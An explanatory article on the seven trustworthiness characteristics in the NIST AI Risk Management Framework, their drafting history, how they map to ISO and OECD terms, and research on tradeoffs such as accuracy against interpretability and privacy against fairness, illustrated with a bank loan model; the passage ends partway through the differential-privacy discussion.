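# The trustworthiness characteristics in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the tradeoffs among them

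## What are the seven characteristics, and what does each one mean?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, technical guidance and voluntary standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. In response, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on January 26, 2023. The framework is a general guide to managing AI risks, where "risk" combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. It is voluntary, applies to any sector or use, and lets each organization decide how much risk to bear. Version 1.0 is still the current text, though NIST is revising it.

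The document has two parts. Part 1 explains what risk is, who the document is for and what makes an AI system trustworthy. The document is meant for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, such as the developer, the deployer or an outside evaluator. Part 2 contains the Core, four groups of activities that NIST calls functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, roles and culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will work and the effects it may have there. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks, which can include withdrawing the system. The seven characteristics are described in Part 1, and Measure has an item for testing each of them.

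NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, and secure and resilient. It should also be accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced. Finally, it should be fair, with harmful bias managed. All seven depend on people and institutions as well as on code. For example, a bank might use a model to screen loan applications. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and flags anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold the bank has chosen. A loan officer sees the flag and makes the decision.

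### How the seven fit together

NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box touching all the others because it relates to all of them. The remaining five appear side by side and are not ranked.

Predicting default accurately is necessary for the bank's model to be trustworthy, but it is not sufficient, because an accurate model might still leak applicants' financial records. If the model cannot predict who will default, its flags are not useful, even if it treats all applicants fairly.

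NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this rules out averaging, so excellent security would not make up for a failure on fairness. But the principle is hard to apply as a formula because NIST provides no common scale for comparing a privacy result with a safety result. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It also says that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting and warns that addressing them usually involves tradeoffs.

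### Valid and reliable

NIST takes several of its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including that of validation, which means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system is therefore valid only for a particular use. If the bank validated its model on car loans, it has not yet shown how well the model works on mortgages.

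A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. In NIST's framework, those conditions are the expected ones, and the period can extend to the system's whole lifetime.

Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. A single accuracy percentage can be misleading. If 5 of every 100 applicants would default, a model that flags nobody is right 95% of the time but useless, because it misses every defaulter. NIST therefore asks for false positive and false negative rates, and for test data that represent the conditions of expected use. It suggests breaking results down by segment of the data. It also says accuracy measures should consider how people and the system work together, which for the bank means checking the officer's decisions as well as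 the model's estimates.

Robustness, for which NIST gives "generalizability" as a synonym, is a system's ability to maintain its performance as circumstances vary, including in unanticipated uses. It also requires that a system in an unexpected setting behave in ways that minimize harm to people. Suppose the bank built its model on data from years of low unemployment, and a recession begins. A robust model would still rank applicants about as well as before. If it could not, the bank would want it to pass doubtful cases to an officer instead of scoring them with unwarranted confidence. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

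Validity and reliability need continued testing or monitoring because conditions change after release. NIST says a human may have to intervene when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

### Safe

Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Somebody has to state those conditions, and a claim of safety applies only under them.

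NIST advises developers to consider safety from the planning stage, run rigorous simulations and test the system in the domain where it will be used. Operators should monitor the system in real time and be able to shut it down, modify it or intervene when it departs from its expected behavior. Risks of serious injury or death should get the highest priority. NIST also suggests borrowing safety practices from transportation and healthcare.

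The Measure function is stricter about safety than the diagram suggests. An organization evaluates or examines security, privacy and fairness and documents what it finds, but it must demonstrate before deployment that the system is valid, reliable and safe. For safety, it must also show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. This is much closer to a pass-fail test, although the organization sets its own risk tolerance.

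The loan model cannot directly injure anyone, so this characteristic probably matters less to the bank than it would to a hospital. It is still relevant because it also covers "property". If the model starts flagging at random, the bank needs to be able to switch it off and go back to manual review.

### Secure and resilient

Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, to return to normal function afterwards, and to degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. Security means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorized access and use. NIST lists several threats specific to machine learning. An attacker may craft inputs that fool a model ("adversarial examples"), corrupt its training data ("data poisoning"), or extract the model or its training data through the interface that returns its results. The vocabulary for such attacks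 is still changing. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released for comment on November 9 uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems.

The bank should expect applicants to learn which entries on the form turn off a flag, and competitors to send the scoring service thousands of invented applications to copy the model. It also has to prepare for problems that no attacker caused. If the feed of repayment histories fails, a resilient system sends applications to officers instead of scoring them with blank fields.

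NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", then says that security includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. These descriptions do not fit together perfectly, since a broken data feed calls for resilience but is not an attack. The distinction still helps divide up work, because guarding against an adversary and planning for an outage require different tests.

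### Accountable and transparent

NIST never defines accountability, but it writes that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency, because people can't be held accountable for a decision if no one can find out how it was made. Under the Govern function, which makes the idea more concrete, an organization should document who is responsible for what, train those people, and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

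The framework defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. The information should suit the person's role and the stage of the system's life. It can cover the design decisions, the training data, the structure of the model, the intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when. People often need this information to get a wrong decision corrected.

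The bank should therefore tell applicants that a model assessed them, record who set the threshold and why, and name someone who is responsible for wrongful refusals. NIST suggests that developers and deployers do more where life or liberty is at risk, and allows them to weigh the cost and the need to protect proprietary information.

Transparency does not guarantee any of the other characteristics. For example, a bank could publish every detail of an unfair model. The diagram puts transparency in the upright box because it is difficult to establish whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and harder still to keep checking as the system changes.

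### Explainable and interpretable

NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. A transparent system allows someone to find out "what happened", an explainable one "how" the system made a decision, and an interpretable one "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. More formally, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in the context of the system's intended purpose.

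Suppose the model flags an applicant with a short repayment history. A record of what happened would show the input data, the estimated probability of default, say 31%, and the bank's threshold of 25%. An account of how the model reached 31% would give the weight of each input and the arithmetic. An account of why it flagged the applicant would be that they have borrowed too little for the bank to judge, and that a year of regular payments on a small loan might change the result.

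The reasoning behind this split comes from an earlier NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). The report builds on fuzzy-trace theory from experimental psychology, which holds that people store information in several forms at once, from the exact number or wording (the "verbatim" form) to its bare meaning (the "gist"). They prefer to base decisions on the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction. An explanation lies near the verbatim end. It describes the process that generated an output, and a developer can use it to find faults. An interpretation gives the gist and connects it to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the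 car to a mechanic.

Broniatowski also describes a loan system at five levels. The top level is its purpose, recommending loans. Below that are the credit score, the neural network that produces the score, the computation, and the physical machines. Each step down answers a "how" question, and each step up answers a "why" question. The two terms are therefore relative to the level from which the question is asked. For example, the credit score is part of how the system recommends loans, and it is also the reason the network is there.

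The kind of account a bank should give therefore depends on who is asking, and more detail can do harm. In one experiment that Broniatowski cites, giving people a transparent model with only a few features did not improve their predictions and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information to handle. Broniatowski concludes that for users without training in data science, a more interpretable system may be less explainable, and vice versa. The support for this is decent but indirect, since most of it comes from research on how people make decisions generally, with only preliminary data on machine learning.

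A lender in the United States needs both. The rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Broniatowski quotes, require a creditor who turns someone down to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The applicant must be able to understand the reasons, and they must match what the model did.

Machine learning researchers are likely to find NIST's uses of "explainability" and "interpretability" reversed. They often use "interpretability" for the study of a model's inner mechanism, such as which components of a neural network produce a given behavior. NIST calls this explainability. Atf and Lewis describe interpretability as analyzing a system's underlying reasoning, and they observe that the literature frequently treats the two terms as synonyms. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, makes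 a different distinction. She calls a model interpretable if its designers constrained its form from the start so that it is useful to someone or obeys the known structure of its domain. She uses "explainable" for a second model that someone builds afterwards to account for a black box.

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes the two concepts as still often conflated and sets out to develop separate psychometric evaluations for them. Until such measures are in general use, a contract or policy that only requires an "interpretable" model is ambiguous, and it would help if its drafters said which meaning they intend.

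### Privacy-enhanced

NIST defines privacy as the norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. These typically concern freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over what others learn about them. Privacy therefore covers more than protecting data from theft. A bank could protect its customers' records perfectly and still intrude on them by searching their purchases for signs of illness or divorce.

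AI poses its own privacy risk because a system can infer things that nobody disclosed. It may identify a person in supposedly anonymous data or deduce a private fact from several harmless ones. NIST recommends privacy-enhancing technologies and data minimization, such as removing identifying details or releasing only aggregate results. These methods can reduce accuracy somewhat when data are sparse.

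The bank should collect only what it needs to estimate default, and make sure outsiders cannot work out a customer's finances from the model's answers. "Enhanced" is comparative, though, and NIST does not say how much privacy is enough. Under the Measure function, the organization only examines and documents the privacy risk.

### Fair, with harmful bias managed

The last characteristic combines fairness with the management of harmful bias, which NIST treats as distinct. Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, and standards for it differ between cultures and between applications. Managing harmful bias is part of making a system fair, but a system can still be unfair afterward. For example, the bank's model may be balanced across every group it scores, but if blind applicants cannot use the application form, they will be missing from the figures.

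NIST recognizes three categories of bias, none of which requires intent to discriminate. It took them from *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), which argues that most attempts to remedy bias address only data and algorithms.

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions whose procedures favor some social groups over others, often because the majority is simply following existing rules. If the bank rarely lent in certain neighborhoods, its records hold few repaid loans from them, and the model inherits the gap.
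- **Computational and statistical bias** is systematic error, as opposed to random error that evens out on average. It often arises from unrepresentative samples. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so a model built on those records may misjudge the kind of applicant it used to refuse.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from the mental shortcuts that people use to make judgments and fill in missing information. A busy loan officer may stop questioning the flags, or notice only the evidence that agrees with them.

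US law uses different categories. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, courts distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. If the bank approved 80% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio would be 0.75, which would be below the threshold for hiring. But there is no uniform test across lending, housing and employment, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant. Disability law often depends on individual circumstances. An employer may have to change a procedure for one applicant,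 and comparing group averages would not reveal that need.

Besides checking the model's flags for differences between groups, the bank therefore has to look at where its records came from, who can apply at all, and what its officers do with a flag. Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not solve the problem, since Schwartz and colleagues warn that human biases are mostly implicit and that awareness alone does not control them. They also hold that no AI system can reach zero risk of bias, which is presumably why this characteristic's name uses the word "managed" rather than "removed".

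## Where did the list come from, and how does it match OECD and ISO terms?

Much of the vocabulary came from Congress, which told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. NIST still had to decide which of these to keep, how to group them and whose definitions to use. It did this largely in public, holding three workshops and taking comments on a concept paper and two drafts before it published the final text in January 2023.

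### From twelve properties to seven characteristics

NIST released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on March 17, 2022. It sorted twelve properties into three classes. The technical characteristics were accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience (which NIST also called "ML security"). Designers and developers control these directly and can measure them with standard tests. The socio-technical characteristics were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. They depend on how people use and perceive a system, and NIST wrote that no automated process could yet measure them. The guiding principles were fairness, accountability and transparency, which NIST described as broader social norms and values from which people could derive concrete requirements.

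The classes were useful in practice because they separated what an engineer can test from what a society has to decide. But the boundaries were awkward. NIST put managing bias in one class and fairness in another, although it held that a system cannot be fair unless it is free of harmful bias. It classed safety as socio-technical, yet the methods it suggested for safety were mostly engineering ones, such as simulation, testing and a quick shutdown.

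NIST released the second draft, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on August 18. It dropped the classes and regrouped the properties into the seven characteristics, combining bias with fairness and accountability with transparency, and moving accuracy and robustness into "valid and reliable". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), called this one of the most significant changes and noted that none of the seven ranked above the others. In the final text, however, NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition for trustworthiness.

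The regrouping also changed what an organization might trade away. In March NIST wrote of "tradeoffs among the technical and socio-technical characteristics", which left out the guiding principles. The bank from the loan example could have read this as permission to give up some accuracy for privacy, but not to trade away fairness or accountability. In August NIST wrote of tradeoffs among "the trustworthiness characteristics", which by then included fairness, accountability and transparency. NIST did not comment on this effect and may not have intended it. Still, a bank that treats fairness as a requirement will make different decisions from one that balances it against other characteristics.

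NIST's August draft says that "tradeoffs are always involved". NIST's final chapter on the seven characteristics, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), changes "always" to "usually", which is easier to defend. A single improvement that harms no other characteristic would disprove "always". For example, if a bank corrects repayments that a clerk entered under the wrong names, its model may become both more accurate and fairer. NIST offers no count to support "usually", but it added three examples of tradeoffs to the final chapter: interpretability against privacy, predictive accuracy against interpretability, and privacy against accuracy when data are sparse.

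Other edits were smaller. Fairness moved from third place to last, but NIST does not rank the characteristics by their order. "Bias is managed" became "with harmful bias managed". Adding "harmful" narrows what an organization has to manage, because NIST holds that bias is not always negative.

Chris McClean, who annotated both drafts for the consultancy Avanade, objected to some of the names. In notes on the August text, McClean argued that an organization can be accountable but a system cannot. McClean also thought that "bias is managed" described somebody's activity and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan. The point about accountability is good, and NIST itself assigns responsibility to people in the framework's Govern function. NIST kept the names, but in the final text it calls all seven "socio-technical system attributes" and adds that accountability and transparency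 also concern a system's internal processes and external setting. This partly answers McClean, but NIST still describes accountability as something a system has.

### Which definitions come from ISO?

In March NIST mostly used its own wording. Accuracy meant how well a model captures a relationship in its training data, and reliability meant whether it consistently produces the same results. A loan model that made the same mistake every time would have counted as reliable. In August NIST switched to ISO definitions, under which a reliable system must perform "as required" and an accurate one must produce results close to the true values.

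In the final framework's chapter on the characteristics, NIST quotes or adapts definitions from two ISO documents, neither of which deals only with AI. ISO 9000:2015 is a general vocabulary for quality management. ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 is a vocabulary for trustworthiness, which ISO published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

| Term in the framework | Source that NIST cites |
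|---|---|
| Validation | ISO 9000:2015 |
| Reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
| Resilience | Adapted from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
| Security, accountability, transparency, explainability, interpretability, privacy, fairness | No ISO definition |

The ISO definitions in the framework cover the properties that engineers have long tested in other products. Four of the seven characteristics have no ISO definition, and "secure and resilient" has one for only one of its two terms. The framework therefore gives no internationally agreed meaning for fairness or transparency. For several of the terms without an ISO definition, NIST cites its own earlier work, including Broniatowski's report on explanation and the report by Schwartz and colleagues on bias.

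The citations also contain a mistake. Right after quoting ISO 9000:2015 on validation, NIST writes that reliability is defined "in the same standard", but cites TS 5723. The August draft had no ISO definition of validation and correctly credited the reliability definition to TS 5723. NIST probably introduced the error when it added the validation sentence. A contract that uses the reliability definition should cite TS 5723.

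In August, NIST quoted TS 5723's definition of safety as requiring that a system not "cause physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. The final text cites the same document but omits the phrase about physical or psychological harm. They can't both be exact quotations, and the later one is presumably a correction. In notes on the March draft, McClean had asked NIST to cover mental as well as physical safety, and the August wording did so explicitly. Whether or not the change is a correction, a company using the final text has to infer from the word "health" that mental safety is covered.

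TS 5723 also defines trustworthiness, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. NIST did not adopt this definition. It calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum", though it also starts from criteria that "are of value to interested parties". Under the ISO definition, the bank could list what applicants, loan officers and regulators expect, and then show evidence that its model meets each expectation. This is easier to audit, but the standard is low if applicants have learned to expect little. NIST's description avoids that problem but gives an auditor nothing definite to check.

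NIST (2023) calls alignment with international standards a top priority for the agency, and it publishes crosswalks, tables that match one framework's terms to another's. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks to ISO standards including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment. INCITS, a US standards body, supplied the current versions of both tables in August 2025. They should help a company that already follows one of these standards avoid duplicating work. They are less useful for comparing definitions, because the standards are mainly about how to run a process. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk is not an endorsement and does not mean that either document fully covers the other.

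### How the seven compare with the OECD principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and updated it in 2024. The Recommendation has five values-based principles. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST uses the OECD's definition of "AI actor" and adapts its definition of an AI system.

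NIST published its *Crosswalk*, labeled "Draft for Comment", with the framework in January 2023. It matches the seven characteristics to terms from the OECD Recommendation and three other policy documents. The table below starts from those matches but uses the OECD's 2024 names for the principles.

| NIST characteristic | OECD principle | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Robustness, security and safety | Close |
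| Secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Close on security |
| Valid and reliable | Robustness, security and safety | Partial: for NIST, robustness only contributes to validity |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; Transparency and explainability | Close, but the OECD has a separate principle for each |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | Partial: the OECD has no separate term for interpretability |
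| Privacy-enhanced | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Close on privacy, which the OECD treats as one right among several |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Close on fairness |
| None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No counterpart |
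| None | The rule of law and democratic values, within the principle on rights | No counterpart |

Most of the differences are about grouping, and a company can handle them by filing the same evidence under a different heading. "Valid and reliable" needs more care because NIST matches it to the OECD's "robustness", and evidence of robustness would satisfy only part of NIST's characteristic. A model can be robust, in that it performs equally well in good times and bad, and still not be valid for a bank's intended purpose.

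The last two rows do not appear in NIST's crosswalk because it has one row for each of the seven characteristics, which leaves no place for an OECD principle that matches none of them. NIST mentions inclusive growth, sustainability and the environment in the framework's executive summary, but it did not make any of them a characteristic. The OECD's principle on human rights also covers matters such as labor rights. The bank's model could do well on all seven characteristics even if the bank used it to replace its loan officers on unfair terms, and only the OECD text has a principle the officers could cite.

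The crosswalk's column on the European Union's AI Act is out of date because NIST worked from the proposed law. The final Act of 2024 keeps accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency as requirements for high-risk systems. It also requires human oversight, which the column omits, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

*A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, sorts about 150 more specific properties under NIST's seven characteristics and connects them to the stages of a system's life. This makes it more useful than NIST's list as a checklist for developers, who more often have to decide something specific, such as whether a blind applicant can complete a form, than work on "fairness" in general.

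### What the White House wants removed

On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that could widen the gap between NIST's framework and the OECD's. The plan, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directed NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This instruction appears in a section on free speech, which also calls for AI bought by the government to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The OECD's 2024 update had moved in the opposite direction, adding language on misinformation and making environmental sustainability explicit.

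How much of the framework NIST would have to change depends on how it reads the instruction. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the framework never mentions misinformation. NIST therefore has nothing to delete on that subject. Its separate profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, does cover misinformation, but the instruction names only the framework.

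The clearest target on diversity is an item in the Govern function that asks organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. NIST's practical reason, given in the August draft, was that a diverse team is more likely to notice problems. The chapter on trustworthiness is more vulnerable to a broad reading because NIST writes there that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity". NIST also refers to "inequitable" outcomes in the executive summary. NIST could delete "equity" from the fairness passage and keep most of the rest, including the three categories of bias. Removing fairness altogether would be hard to reconcile with the 2020 Act, in which Congress named both fairness and bias among the terms NIST was to define.

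The passages closest to climate change are the executive summary's remarks on the environment and sustainability, and an item in the Measure function on the environmental impact of training and managing models. The ISO definition of safety also covers danger to "the environment", but it seems unlikely to count as a reference to climate change, because environmental dangers include ones unrelated to the climate, such as chemical spills.

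The administration argues for neutrality. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI systems must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). This argument has some merit, because people disagree about whether "equity" means equal treatment or more equal results, and a measurement agency has reason to avoid terms that people cannot apply consistently. Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* cites critics who fear that the administration's approach will sideline discussion of algorithmic fairness and human rights.

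Kratsios's argument fits chatbots better than the framework as a whole. It concerns the opinions a language model might express, while much of NIST's fairness passage concerns systems that sort people, like the loan model. Deleting a word from the framework would not make such a system more objective. The critics' fear is also only partly justified, because the framework is voluntary and the bank would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The deletion would probably have more effect on organizations in areas with weaker discrimination law, because they have little besides voluntary guidance to prompt them to look for unequal outcomes.

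President Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). New drafts such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) use the abbreviation "SI".

The revision has been slow. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides dated March 27, listed a revised framework among the agency's future work, and by June NIST's website said the revision was under way. NIST had released no revised text by early December, so organizations that follow the framework are still using the version with the passages on equity and the environment.

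## When does improving one characteristic weaken another?

The framework lists four tensions: accuracy against interpretability, interpretability against privacy, privacy against accuracy (with effects on fairness), and accuracy against robustness. NIST hedges all four with phrases such as "under certain conditions" and describes no experiments. Researchers have tested each tension, and all four can occur, but how much an organization loses depends on the kind and amount of data it has and how much computing it can afford.

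### Accuracy and interpretability

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. The usual argument for this tradeoff is that the world is complicated, so a model simple enough for a person to follow must leave something out. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for income or missed payments. These columns already hold much of what a neural network would have to extract from raw text or pixels. Rudin argued that when such data is carefully prepared, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complex model.

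One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release, and which requires more than 130 inputs. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The simpler model may do better in practice, because if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

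Another example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that date back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. After the team corrected them, the most accurate models were simple ones. Testing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit of interpretability.

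These examples show that the tradeoff is sometimes absent, but they don't show how often. Matching COMPAS proves little if COMPAS is a weak model, although Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better. Rudin had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black-box model, but that was based on Rudin's own projects.

Later comparisons support a milder version of the claim. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. On one dataset, logistic regression, one of the simple methods Rudin recommends, scored 0.701 and the best opaque model scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and the best opaque model scored 0.638. This second gap is large, though Rudin might reply that better data preparation would have closed it.

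XNNTab is a neural network with a more readable internal structure. It came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the seventh. It was never more than 0.001 behind an ordinary neural network. Making the network interpretable therefore barely reduced its performance, and most of the remaining gap came from using a neural network instead of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

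*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller loss of accuracy across 55 datasets. Its three interpretable models averaged between 82.79% and 82.88%, compared with 82.91% for their opaque counterpart. Each interpretable model predicts by taking a weighted average of known cases, so a user can see which cases counted most. However, a neural network still determines which cases are similar, and that part remains opaque.

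The apparent size of the tradeoff therefore depends on what counts as interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many so-called glass-box models are too complex for people to use. Such a model might plot how each pair of inputs affects the prediction, but the plots can be so irregular that an expert cannot check them against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike replaces each plot with a single smooth hill and argues that this can match the accuracy of standard models of the same type if it captures the right pairs of inputs. Even then, greater accuracy requires someone to inspect more plots.

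Choosing an interpretable model can increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train. A bank that rebuilds its loan model a few times a year could probably accept the longer training time.

The extra computing required is far greater for language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured it at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict Python code. In some of them, they forced most of the weights, which set the strength of the connections, to be zero. Only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

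They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, and counted the remaining connections. Fewer connections meant a simpler "circuit" for the task. This tests what NIST calls explainability, since it concerns the model's mechanism.

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had only nine connections. But at a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its capability and made its circuits simpler.

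The tradeoff is therefore real for a model of a given size, but a developer can escape it by training a larger one. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They also point out that small circuits are only a proxy for human understanding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides more direct evidence by finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But this result also comes from small models.

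### Interpretability and privacy

Explaining a model's outputs can weaken privacy. An explanation describes how a model responds to one person's data, and models often respond differently to people whose records they were trained on. A model may have partly memorized those records, which makes its predictions for them more certain and less sensitive to small changes in the data. An attacker can look for this pattern to work out whether someone was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. The harm may be slight for a bank's customers, but if a model was built from the records of an HIV clinic, learning that someone was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

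In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested whether attackers could identify who was in a model's training data from explanations that score how much each input influenced the output. One common type of explanation calculates how the output would change if each input changed slightly. These scores tend to vary more when a case is close to the model's decision boundary, and training records tend to be farther from it. Attackers who measured this variation learned a significant amount about who was in the training data.

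Explanations that point to particular training records are riskier. In a 2019 version of the paper, the same researchers showed that attackers could use such explanations to reconstruct significant parts of the training set, and that minorities were more vulnerable than majority groups. This matters for models that predict from similar known cases, like those in the 55-dataset comparison. If a bank explained a refusal by showing the most similar past borrowers, it would disclose other people's finances.

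The tension between explainability and privacy is much weaker when the model is simple. A model made of three rules about age and past crimes can be read in full, and if the rules were derived from thousands of cases, they reveal very little about any one person. Rudin suggests that privacy problems may also be easier to detect in an interpretable model. How much an explanation reveals also depends on its content. The short list of principal reasons that US law requires from a lender should reveal less than a precise score for every input.

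Keeping a model opaque does not make it private. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that extract training data from language models without needing any explanation of their output. The attacker gives a model the beginning of a passage and lets it continue. Larger models are more susceptible to exact reconstruction. An organization that refuses to explain its decisions may therefore lose interpretability and still leak data.

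### Privacy, accuracy and fairness

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger the guarantee. $\delta$ is a tiny amount by which a probability can exceed the limit set by $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, adding a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, adding the record could multiply the probability by almost 3,000.

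To train a neural network privately, developers usually change how it learns from each record. Each record produces a gradient, which indicates how the model should change to fit that record better. Private training first shrinks ("clips") any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record has too much influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide the remaining influence.

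Both steps tend to hurt small groups most. Once a model fits the majority well, the majority's gradients are small, so clipping doesn't change them. People in a group that the model has not yet learned to handle still have large gradients, which clipping shrinks. The noise also stays the same size no matter how small the group is. Suppose clipping limits each person's gradient to 1, and the noise is typically around 50. A group of 5,000 people whose gradients all point in the same direction can contribute up to 5,000, far more than the noise. A similar group of 50 can contribute only 50, so the noise may cancel out its contribution.

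In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. They trained neural networks with and without differential privacy and compared their accuracy for each group. In a model that classified gender from photographs, differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for Black faces than for white faces. The model trained without it was already less accurate for Black faces, so differential privacy widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in classifying the sentiment of text.

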